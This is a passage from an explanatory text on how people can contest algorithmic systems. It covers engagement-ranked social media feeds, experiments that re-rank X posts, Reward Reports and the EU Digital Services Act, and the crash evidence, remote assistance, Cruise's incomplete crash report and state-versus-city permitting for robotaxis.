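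Public rules can fill part of this gap without requiring each driver to file a request. New York and Chicago publish data on ride-hailing trips. Colorado requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. That law grew partly out of FairFare, a project that pools American drivers' records. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions, including on working conditions and equal treatment, at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The expert could ask for the waiting times and refusals that no driver's file contains.

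## Social media feeds: documenting and disputing what is optimized

A social media feed is a personal list of posts that a platform's software selects and orders. Most large platforms design it mainly to increase engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Uber drivers can compare what their trips paid, but feed users have no comparable figure to dispute. Each user sees a different list, and nobody outside the company sees the posts that were left out. The selection also affects people who have never opened the app, because its users vote, talk and treat their neighbours partly according to what they have read.

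### How a platform ranks a feed

When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. Models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it or share it. The platform multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* that its staff have chosen, then adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*(like) + *w*₂*p*(reply) + *w*₃*p*(share) + …

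The posts with the highest scores go to the top. For example, a user might have a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For an insult aimed at a political party, the chances might be 5 per cent and 4 per cent. If a like and a reply each count for one point, the photo scores 0.11 and the insult 0.09. If a reply counts for ten points, the photo scores 0.20 and the insult 0.45. The predictions are the same in both cases, so a complaint about their accuracy would not address the decision to give replies more points, which put the insult first.

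A ranked feed can differ greatly from an unranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examines posts from two feeds that X offered in 2023, the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of followed accounts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often.

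People sometimes stop to read things they would rather not have seen, so engagement does not always reveal what they want, though platforms can argue that it does. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit that collected the engagement-based and chronological Twitter feeds of the same users at the same time. It reports that the engagement-based feed contained more emotional posts and more attacks on the other side, which were not necessarily the posts users said they preferred.

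Ranking can also change the behaviour it predicts, as police forecasts can. When a user replies angrily to an insult, the software becomes more likely to show them more insults. The user may come to believe that most supporters of the other party talk that way. People who write posts can see which ones spread, and may write more like them. The next model then learns from all this activity.

### Re-ranking X without its help

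To find out how a feed's ranking affects people, researchers have to change it for some users and leave it alone for others. For a long time, this generally required the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) avoided that with a browser extension that participants added to Chrome or Edge. The extension intercepted their "For you" feed on X, sent the posts to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order.

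A large language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The participants were American Democrats and Republicans, recruited in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. At least 5 per cent of the posts in their feeds had to be political. According to the 2024 preprint, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose ranking stayed the same. The changes began after three days of ordinary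 use and lasted a week.

Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey.

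Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably did not guess what answers the researchers hoped for. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had removed no posts because it was wary of censorship.

Two degrees is a small change for one person, and both intervals come close to zero. The comparison with three years indicates the size of the effect, but it does not mean that a week of calmer posts undoes three years of hostility. The researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment, among partisans who used X on a computer during an election season.

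The experiment also tested a kind of content rather than X's objective. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement probably raises political posts, including hostile ones. But hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, and moving hostile posts down had no measurable effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. This suggests that X could show fewer of them without losing much engagement, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest loss.

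### Five alternatives over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if Google's classifiers rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. A second did the same and also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The last added news from credible outlets.

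Averaged over the five, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. They spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

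The benefit was small but measurable after months of use, a period the ten-day experiment was too short to test. It might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since the extension did not work on phone apps. Stray and colleagues also expect people to change what they write once a different kind of post spreads.

In both experiments, the researchers decided which posts should rank higher or lower. Users could object to that decision, as they could to X's, but only after finding out what it was.

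### What a Reward Report contains

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed the Reward Report, a document that records what a system optimises and why, whom it affects, what feedback its designers expect, and what has changed since the last version. The name comes from the reward function in reinforcement learning, but the idea suits any system that an operator keeps retraining, including a feed. Its intended readers include trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups, and it is meant to help outsiders audit design choices and contest them in court.

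*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a six-part template. One example is MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive recommendations.

| Part | What it covers | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates and a contact | The GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota, since August 1997 |
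| Optimisation intent | The goal, what the reward measures, what staff monitor without optimising, and known failures | Recommend films the user will rate highly. The reward combines predicted ratings with popularity. Staff also monitor active users and logins. No known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who has an interest, what explanations people get and how they can contest results | Users and researchers count as stakeholders, but film producers are out of scope. Users see predicted ratings, can choose another recommendation model and can make requests on a forum |
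| Implementation | The exact reward, the data, the algorithm and its limits | The formula below. New ratings change the predictions at once, but the system does not plan for later effects |
| Evaluation | Tests and the standards the system must meet | Tests of accuracy, diversity and popularity on stored ratings. No required standard |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, and a log of changes | Review after a major update, a large shift in the monitored figures or many complaints. The log runs from 1997 to 2015 |

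The fourth part gives the MovieLens reward exactly:

0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(number of ratings in the past ten days)

Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. A little-known film with ranks of 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity scores 0.875. A current hit with ranks of 0.88 and 0.95 scores 0.887 and appears first, although its predicted rating is lower. Before version 4.0, in November 2014, popularity did not count, so the little-known film would have come first. A user who preferred the old order could therefore identify the change and ask to have it reversed.

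The report also explains why MovieLens changed how it treats new users. In 2003 the site began requiring 15 ratings before it recommended anything, which took people an average of 6.8 minutes, and 12.6 per cent never finished. In 2014 it instead let newcomers choose between groups of films.

The entry on feedback may be the most useful one for a critic. In it, the designers state that changes in users' taste probably come more from outside influences than from MovieLens. They also acknowledge that the site's data are too coarse to detect its own influence, partly because the data show when someone rated a film but not when they watched it. The designers therefore cannot test their assumption. This hardly matters for a small film site, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, the same statement would give a regulator good reason to demand better data.

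A model card, the best-known form of AI documentation, describes a fixed model, including its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a new card for every version would leave out why the designers chose the objective, what they expected to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. They consider the log of changes the key difference from a model card, because it shows how earlier expectations compared with what happened.

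Another of their examples is an illustrative report on a system that manages traffic at a Californian motorway exit. It shows how the log could help people who never use a system. Residents of a nearby city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials find an earlier entry in the log noting that the system slowed such vehicles near the exit, which had pushed them onto residential roads. The officials then set up a task force to recommend changes.

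Operators have taken some part in this work. Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a report about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, but compiled the MovieLens report themselves from the project's published history. Neither example shows a company keeping its own report up to date when the contents are embarrassing.

Publishing the formula would be difficult for a commercial feed because the weights may help competitors and spammers, whereas a university group loses nothing by publishing. The platform could still disclose that a reply counts ten times as much as a like while keeping the details of its spam detection secret. But the operator writes the report, and could fill in all six parts without mentioning hostility. The template lets an operator name a group that can demand an audit. Without such a group, or a law that requires an answer, readers could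 learn what the platform optimises but have no way to change it.

### Europe's rules for platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, sets out detailed procedures for individual disputes. If a platform removes a photographer's post as nudity, Article 17 requires it to send a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the rule it applied and any use of automation. The photographer then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint using software alone. After that, the photographer can take the case to a certified out-of-court dispute body for no more than a nominal fee. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the photographer can still go to court.

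These procedures often change the result. In early 2026 the European Commission said that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them. Dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people presumably appeal when they think they have a strong case.

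Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. They must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to public debate, elections and health, and pay for an independent audit every year. Researchers can request access to public data to study these risks and, since October 2025, approved researchers can also request internal data.

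Regulators and courts have begun to enforce several of these duties:

- **A feed without profiling:** In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta. Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed, and the court ordered Meta to preserve their choice.
- **Complaints:** The same month, the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta's appeal procedure broke the rules because users could not add explanations or evidence.
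- **Researchers' access:** In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
- **The ranking itself:** In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover its move to a recommendation system based on Grok, its sister company's AI model. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, and cited the personalised recommendations along with endless scrolling and autoplay.

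### No appeal against the objective

The photographer would have the same rights if the platform had left the post up but shown it to fewer people as a penalty for breaking its rules, because such a demotion is a restriction under the Act. But if the post reached few people because the software predicted it would get few likes, the platform has imposed no penalty and does not have to provide a statement of reasons. A user whose feed fills with insults also has no decision to appeal, and neither do the people insulted in the posts.

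Individual complaints would also not reveal this kind of harm because, like slow charging in one district, it shows up only when someone compares many people. No single user in the experiment on X could have proved the average change of about two degrees.

Outsiders can sometimes measure a pattern without being able to explain it. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right party AfD than from any other party. Engagement explained part of this, but unknown factors related to party affiliation also contributed. A rival party could not tell from these results whether to complain about X's weights, its data or the behaviour of its users.

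The Act does offer an indirect route, since anyone who uses a platform can complain to the national regulator that the company has broken the Act, for example by failing to reduce a serious risk. The TikTok case shows that the Commission is willing to question a ranking on such grounds. However, the regulator decides whether to investigate, and the user has no right to a review of the objective within a fixed time, whereas the photographer has both a deadline and an outside body to turn to.

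### Switching the algorithm off

People who can't appeal against a ranking might still be able to leave it. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and others kept the feed they already had. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

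Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among users who had previously had a chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithm were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

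The accounts people followed help explain this. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users later switched to a chronological feed. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the users who already had a chronological feed had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

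Neither switch affected hostility between the parties, and large experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also found no effect on it. This is consistent with the re-ranking experiments, because a chronological feed shows every post from the accounts a person follows without moving the hostile ones down. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but spreads it more evenly over the accounts people already follow.

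A feed without profiling can still be useful to people who value privacy or want to see friends' posts in chronological order. But it is a weak remedy for harm to society, and few people may use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76 per cent had the algorithmic feed, which was X's default.

Finer controls have also had limited effect. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied more than 20,000 volunteers who used YouTube's buttons to reject videos. The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent. These buttons give the software feedback on one video but don't change its objective.

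### Letting communities write the values

A more ambitious proposal would let users change the objective itself. In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) suggests that communities write "value profiles", machine-readable statements of what they care about and the rights and duties they recognise. Each user would choose which profiles apply in which situation, such as "Scientific Discourse" for a news feed and "Family-Friendly" for a group chat. The platform would interpret the profiles and settle conflicts between them by rules published in advance.

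All profiles would have to follow common rules, based on human rights and existing law, that communities could not change. A group that disagreed with its community's profile could copy it, alter it and start its own community. People on the same platform could therefore have feeds with different objectives.

An obvious objection is the effort required, since most people never change a default. Mayer acknowledges the burden of managing many profiles and relies on good interface design to reduce it. Choosing a ready-made profile would be easier than adjusting dozens of settings, but somebody still has to write and maintain each profile, and the people with time for that may not be typical of the community. The platform would also have to assign a profile to everyone who chose none, so the dispute over the default would continue.

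Profiles could also be manipulated. A company could write a "healthy living" profile that favours its own products, or a political group could join a community to rewrite its rules. Mayer proposes independent bodies to audit the platforms, and members could leave with a copy of the old profile, but only if they noticed the takeover. Spammers could also use a published profile to learn what kind of post will rank well.

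The third objection is that people would choose profiles that confirm what they already think. Mayer counts this among the main risks and replies that the system must actively encourage dialogue between communities, but doesn't say how. The experiments suggest that the choice of profile would matter. One community could adopt a ranking like the one that made partisans two degrees warmer towards their opponents, while another adopted the opposite ranking, which the common rules would allow because most hostile political posts are legal. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study reported slightly fewer positive experiences with the calmer rankings, so people might not keep them if they were free to choose.

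Mayer's paper describes a design but no trial, so nobody yet knows which profiles people would choose. Even if the choice worked perfectly for users, it would leave out the people they read about. Members of a community that prefers insults about immigrants would get the feed they asked for, while immigrants living nearby, who may not use the platform, would have no say in the profile.

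## Robotaxis: who decides whether they may use a city's streets

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software instead of a person. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American service and was operating in 15 cities by October 2026. Its passengers have chosen the ride, but the cars also affect people who have not, such as a cyclist who has to swerve around a stopped car or a patient whose ambulance they delay. Like the people insulted in a social media feed, these people may have no account with the company, and they receive no decision they could appeal. Their city council might speak for them, but in states such as California and Pennsylvania it cannot keep the cars out.

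### How driverless cars change a street

A human taxi driver who meets a fire engine in a narrow street can reverse, mount the kerb or follow a firefighter's hand signals. A robotaxi generally stops when its software cannot work out what to do. Engineers aim for a "minimal risk condition", a state in which the car can wait with as little danger as possible, ideally at the roadside. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions this approach because a stationary car can endanger other people. It cites reports that a Waymo blocked paramedics on their way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, and that Waymo cars caused traffic chaos during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

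Many traffic lights went dark in that power cut. Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the company later explained that cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm this, and the answers came late because there were so many requests at once. A hesitant human driver holds up a few people, but because Waymo's cars all ran the same software, the whole fleet hesitated at the same time.

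On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, published a letter to the developers of driverless cars. In it, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to NHTSA (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that such scenes are not rare "edge cases". He called the developers to meetings by the end of the month and mentioned the agency's enforcement powers, but did not set a deadline for a solution or say how many incidents there had been.

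The risk is higher in some parts of a city than in others. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district's unusually high number of emergency calls may explain the cluster, but it also makes a blocked street there more likely to delay help.

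Robotaxis also have effects that are less dangerous but more constant. In 2024, Waymos waiting between trips in a San Francisco car park honked at one another at night, waking people who lived beside it, until the company changed the software. In Philadelphia, Waymo's cars spent months mapping the streets in three dimensions with cameras and lasers before the company carried any passengers there. Anyone walking past might appear in the recordings, and council members wanted to know how the company collected the data.

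Driverless cars could also take work from people who drive for a living. PhillyVoice (2026) reported that about 60,000 gig workers in Philadelphia are contractors for companies like Uber and Lyft. Such drivers may already be disputing how an app sets their pay, but winning that dispute would not help a driver who gets no trips. Waymo responded that it creates jobs for technicians, cleaners and depot managers, and often hires from ride-hailing companies, but it gave no figures for comparison.

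### The crash evidence in their favour

The strongest reason to allow robotaxis is that they crash less. The best independent evidence comes from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

A simple count of crashes would have been unfair to Waymo, because around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, whereas companies had to tell NHTSA even about a car that scraped its underside on a parking ramp. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes would have been reported. Of these,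 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had travelled about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. According to Waymo's summary, an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles and accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. So people outside the cars seem to benefit too.

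The two comparisons agree less well for individual cities:

| City | IIHS: crashes a person would report to police | Waymo: crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |

The columns cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the choice of human drivers probably also matters. Waymo adjusts its figures for human drivers to represent the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and crashes are more common in busy districts. The IIHS researchers used mileage for whole regions. Before accepting a company's percentage, a city council should ask which human drivers the company compared its cars with.

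Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk or half asleep. A sober, attentive taxi driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, since at the national rate human drivers would have only about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

These results also apply only to Waymo. Its competitors don't publish how far their cars drive without a human, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars may be relatively good at junctions. But the method cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often overall.

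None of these figures measures the harm described in NHTSA's letter. If a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for four minutes without hitting anything, the delay may never appear in a crash report, even if the patient dies. The firefighters' complaints can therefore be justified even if the crash record is excellent.

### What outsiders can find out

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and anyone can download the reports. Since 2025, companies have not had to report many of the most minor incidents. They have never had to report their mileage or whether a human was driving during those miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warned that the current system could not keep track of a large expansion, because researchers have to read and classify every crash description by hand.

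Permits show what a company may do, such as carrying passengers without a safety driver. California also requires companies to report stuck cars to the state, and that information is closer to what a fire department needs to know.

Outsiders know least about the people who help the cars from a distance. When the software can't reliably work out how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who usually gives advice or approval without steering. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). A fleet whose cars need help once every thousand miles can probably cope with a power cut, but one whose cars need it every few miles may come to a halt.

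The companies did answer some of Markey's other questions. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Messages between these overseas assistants and the cars take an average of 250 milliseconds in one direction, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. A car at 25 miles an hour travels nearly three metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters little if the car is waiting at a junction, as it often will be. The companies also said that their software rejects dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

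In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026), a critic of the industry, accepted that remote assistance may make the cars safer. The companies could help settle the matter by publishing the number of assistance requests per thousand miles, which would reveal little about how their software works.

### What Cruise left out

The reliability of crash reports also depends on the companies that write them. In 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo together had hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco. City emergency crews had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recounts.

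On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to a safe place at the roadside. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began to brief officials. But the company's public account ended at the car's first stop, before the dragging, and its written report to NHTSA also left the dragging out. In meetings with officials, staff played a video of the crash, in some cases over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had hoped officials would see the dragging in the video for themselves.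 California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the dragging and that it had learned of it from another agency.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The injured woman was under the car and could not have corrected Cruise's account, and bystanders had no access to the car's cameras. The omission came out because two agencies compared what Cruise had told them. Requiring companies to hand over the complete recording after any injury would make finding such omissions depend less on luck. It would also strengthen the evidence in favour of robotaxis, because the IIHS study relied on descriptions written by the companies. Police reports offer a partial check on the most serious crashes,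 and Waymo uses them for those.

### California: two state permits and no city veto

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates the vehicle, while the states license the driver and set the traffic rules. A robotaxi doesn't fit this division easily because the vehicle is also the driver. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that the agency had started work on national standards for how well these cars must drive. For now, the decision is mostly up to the states.

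In California, a company has to satisfy two state agencies:

1. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive themselves on public roads. It has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use.
2. The Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Cities, competitors and members of the public can file a formal protest. The commission has to consider a protest but may reject it.

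A city cannot grant or refuse permits for robotaxis. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in San Francisco despite the city's objections. A week later, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire engine and collided with it. The motor vehicle department then limited how many cars Cruise could operate, which the city had no power to do.

Something similar has since happened in San Diego. After Waymo announced its plans for the city in November 2025, the board of the Metropolitan Transit System voted 12 to 1 to oppose any expansion without local regulation and to send protests to both state agencies. KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* explains that the transit system runs the region's public transport and also administers taxis in ten cities. It can therefore set conditions for taxis with drivers, but not for driverless ones.

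The commission approved Waymo anyway, and the service opened in September 2026. On 14 September the city council unanimously asked the state to give cities more control, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The council also urged companies to keep their cars out of bike lanes and asked the airport authority to ban the cars, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. Waymo's policy manager called the resolution premature and said the company had trained nearly 300 local first responders. The resolution binds neither the company nor the state. The mayor, Todd Gloria, had welcomed the service.

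The state has given local officials some power over robotaxis once they are on the road. Under rules adopted in 2026, a company must answer a call from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically order its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and a company that disobeys may lose its permit (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Since 1 July, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice, and it has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

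These powers suit the problem in NHTSA's letter better than a protest does. A fire captain can clear robotaxis from a street during a fire, although two minutes is a long time if the engine is already waiting behind one. But the captain cannot keep them away from the station every day, and the police notices may be more useful for that. A city could count the notices by street, as the proposals for contesting Amsterdam's camera cars would do with parking appeals, and show the state where the same fault keeps recurring.

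### Philadelphia, Minneapolis and New York

Pennsylvania has made its transport department, PennDOT, the only authority over driverless cars. Waymo began testing in Philadelphia in July 2025 with drivers on board. When the city council held a hearing on 12 May 2026, the company sent only written testimony. Its spokesperson said this was sufficient and that "relitigating this decision in the City Council ignores the law". Council members instead questioned a city official, who said many of their questions were for PennDOT to answer. Once PennDOT certifies the driverless service, the company must give the city just ten days' notice.

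Waymo was legally right, but it could have answered the council's questions at the hearing without conceding that the city had any authority over it. The council wanted to know how the police would ticket a car without a driver and whether anyone could hack the remote assistance.

Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars. Its legislature failed to pass one in spring 2026, partly because members disagreed about safety and jobs. Minneapolis then drafted its own ordinance, described in MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). From October 2027, it would have required each robotaxi to carry a human monitor who had a driving licence and was paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a de facto ban, while Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, described it as a starting point that would protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers.

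At a public hearing in September, drivers described what they would lose. MPR News' *Waymo in Minneapolis* (2026) reported that Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, said human drivers sometimes cancelled his rides without warning and that he might prefer a driverless car. Drivers and riders like Salisbury both have a direct stake in how the streets are used, and the ordinance would have helped one group while somewhat hurting the other.

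The council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October 2026, and the mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed it the next day. In the letter quoted by FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he agreed that cities should have a role but objected that the ordinance ignored kerb space, emergency response, insurance and privacy. This objection is only partly fair, because a monitor with access to the steering wheel could move a stuck car out of an ambulance's way. On 15 October the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The day before, neighbouring St Paul had decided to study the effects on drivers, disabled people and emergency services before writing any rules.

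New York's legislators also failed to agree. Early in 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan for lack of support. Waymo's permits to test in the city expired in April, and by May nobody had renewed them. Because New York does not allow a commercial service without new legislation, doing nothing keeps the cars out. Minnesota has not acted either, and its law is unclear. Some council members believe companies may already operate without drivers, while a state senator working on a bill believes they may not. Under Pennsylvania's law, if a city does nothing, the cars can operate there as soon as PennDOT approves them. State law therefore determines which side benefits from delay, and that side has little reason to compromise.

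### Traffic cones and street observatories

In July 2023, before the commission's vote, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed people how to disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car's sensors registered an obstruction, and it stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. Waymo called the tactic vandalism.

Stopping a car with a cone is resistance, but the activists also made a demand by timing the campaign for the vote and encouraging people to send comments to the commission. The campaign drew attention to residents who had no vote, and anyone with a cone could join in. It did not change the result. Stopped cars also block the street for cyclists and ambulances, which is some of the same harm the activists were protesting.

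Researchers have tried more peaceful ways to involve street users. In 2024, the British-led project "AI in the street" set up five "observatories", four in British cities and one in Logan, Australia (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, *Reciprocity Deficits*, 2025). Small groups of residents, officials or local workers took part in walks, mapping workshops and interviews about the technology around them.

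In Coventry, residents walked along a road that is part of a test site for automated vehicles and looked for the equipment. They found boxes that communicate with the test cars, mounted high on lampposts and traffic lights. One participant said of such equipment, "it is not designed for me." The road had notices about speed cameras, number-plate recognition and the planning application for the test site, but people experienced them as announcements they could not reply to. In Cambridge, a notice about AI cameras hung at the eye level of a standing adult, so a wheelchair user could not read it.

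Taylor and colleagues call this a "reciprocity deficit". They take the idea from the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who thought that streets work because the people on them watch and respond to one another. A pedestrian can catch a driver's eye before crossing, but a sensor on a lamppost records the pedestrian and sends the data elsewhere. Posting more notices would not remove the deficit, because the pedestrian still could not influence what happens.

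The groups were small and made up of volunteers, and several included artists or people who already worked on city technology, so the results do not show how common these feelings are. The walks gave no one power over the test site, but they did produce specific requests. Coventry residents suggested using the traffic sensors to make the street quieter and less polluted, and people in Logan, where a company was testing delivery drones, wanted the drones to bring meals to elderly residents, according to the University of Warwick's *AI innovation missing the mark for local communities*. A council that ran such walks before a robotaxi service opened could give the company or the state a list of crossings, school gates and fire stations to avoid.

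### State rules or local consent

Supporters of uniform state rules argue that it is hard to run one service under many sets of rules. A trip across San Diego County can pass through several cities, and a car that had to stop at each boundary would be little use. A state agency can also afford engineers who understand the software, which a small town cannot. And a local veto can serve well-organised groups at the expense of others. Leonia's street closures, discussed earlier, would have pushed traffic towards its neighbours, and a city council may listen more closely to its taxi drivers than to a blind resident whose rides keep getting cancelled.

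Delaying robotaxis may also lead to more injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers are in 3.77. A fleet that drove 10 million miles a year in Minneapolis would be in about 7 such crashes instead of 38. This assumes that every mile replaces one that a person would have driven. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis may instead attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than driving, and weaken its funding. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the fleet would prevent about 12 injury crashes a year instead of 31. If the share fell below about 18 per cent, the fleet would prevent none. Cities that run buses therefore have good reason to ask what share of robotaxi miles would replace human driving before they accept the safety argument.

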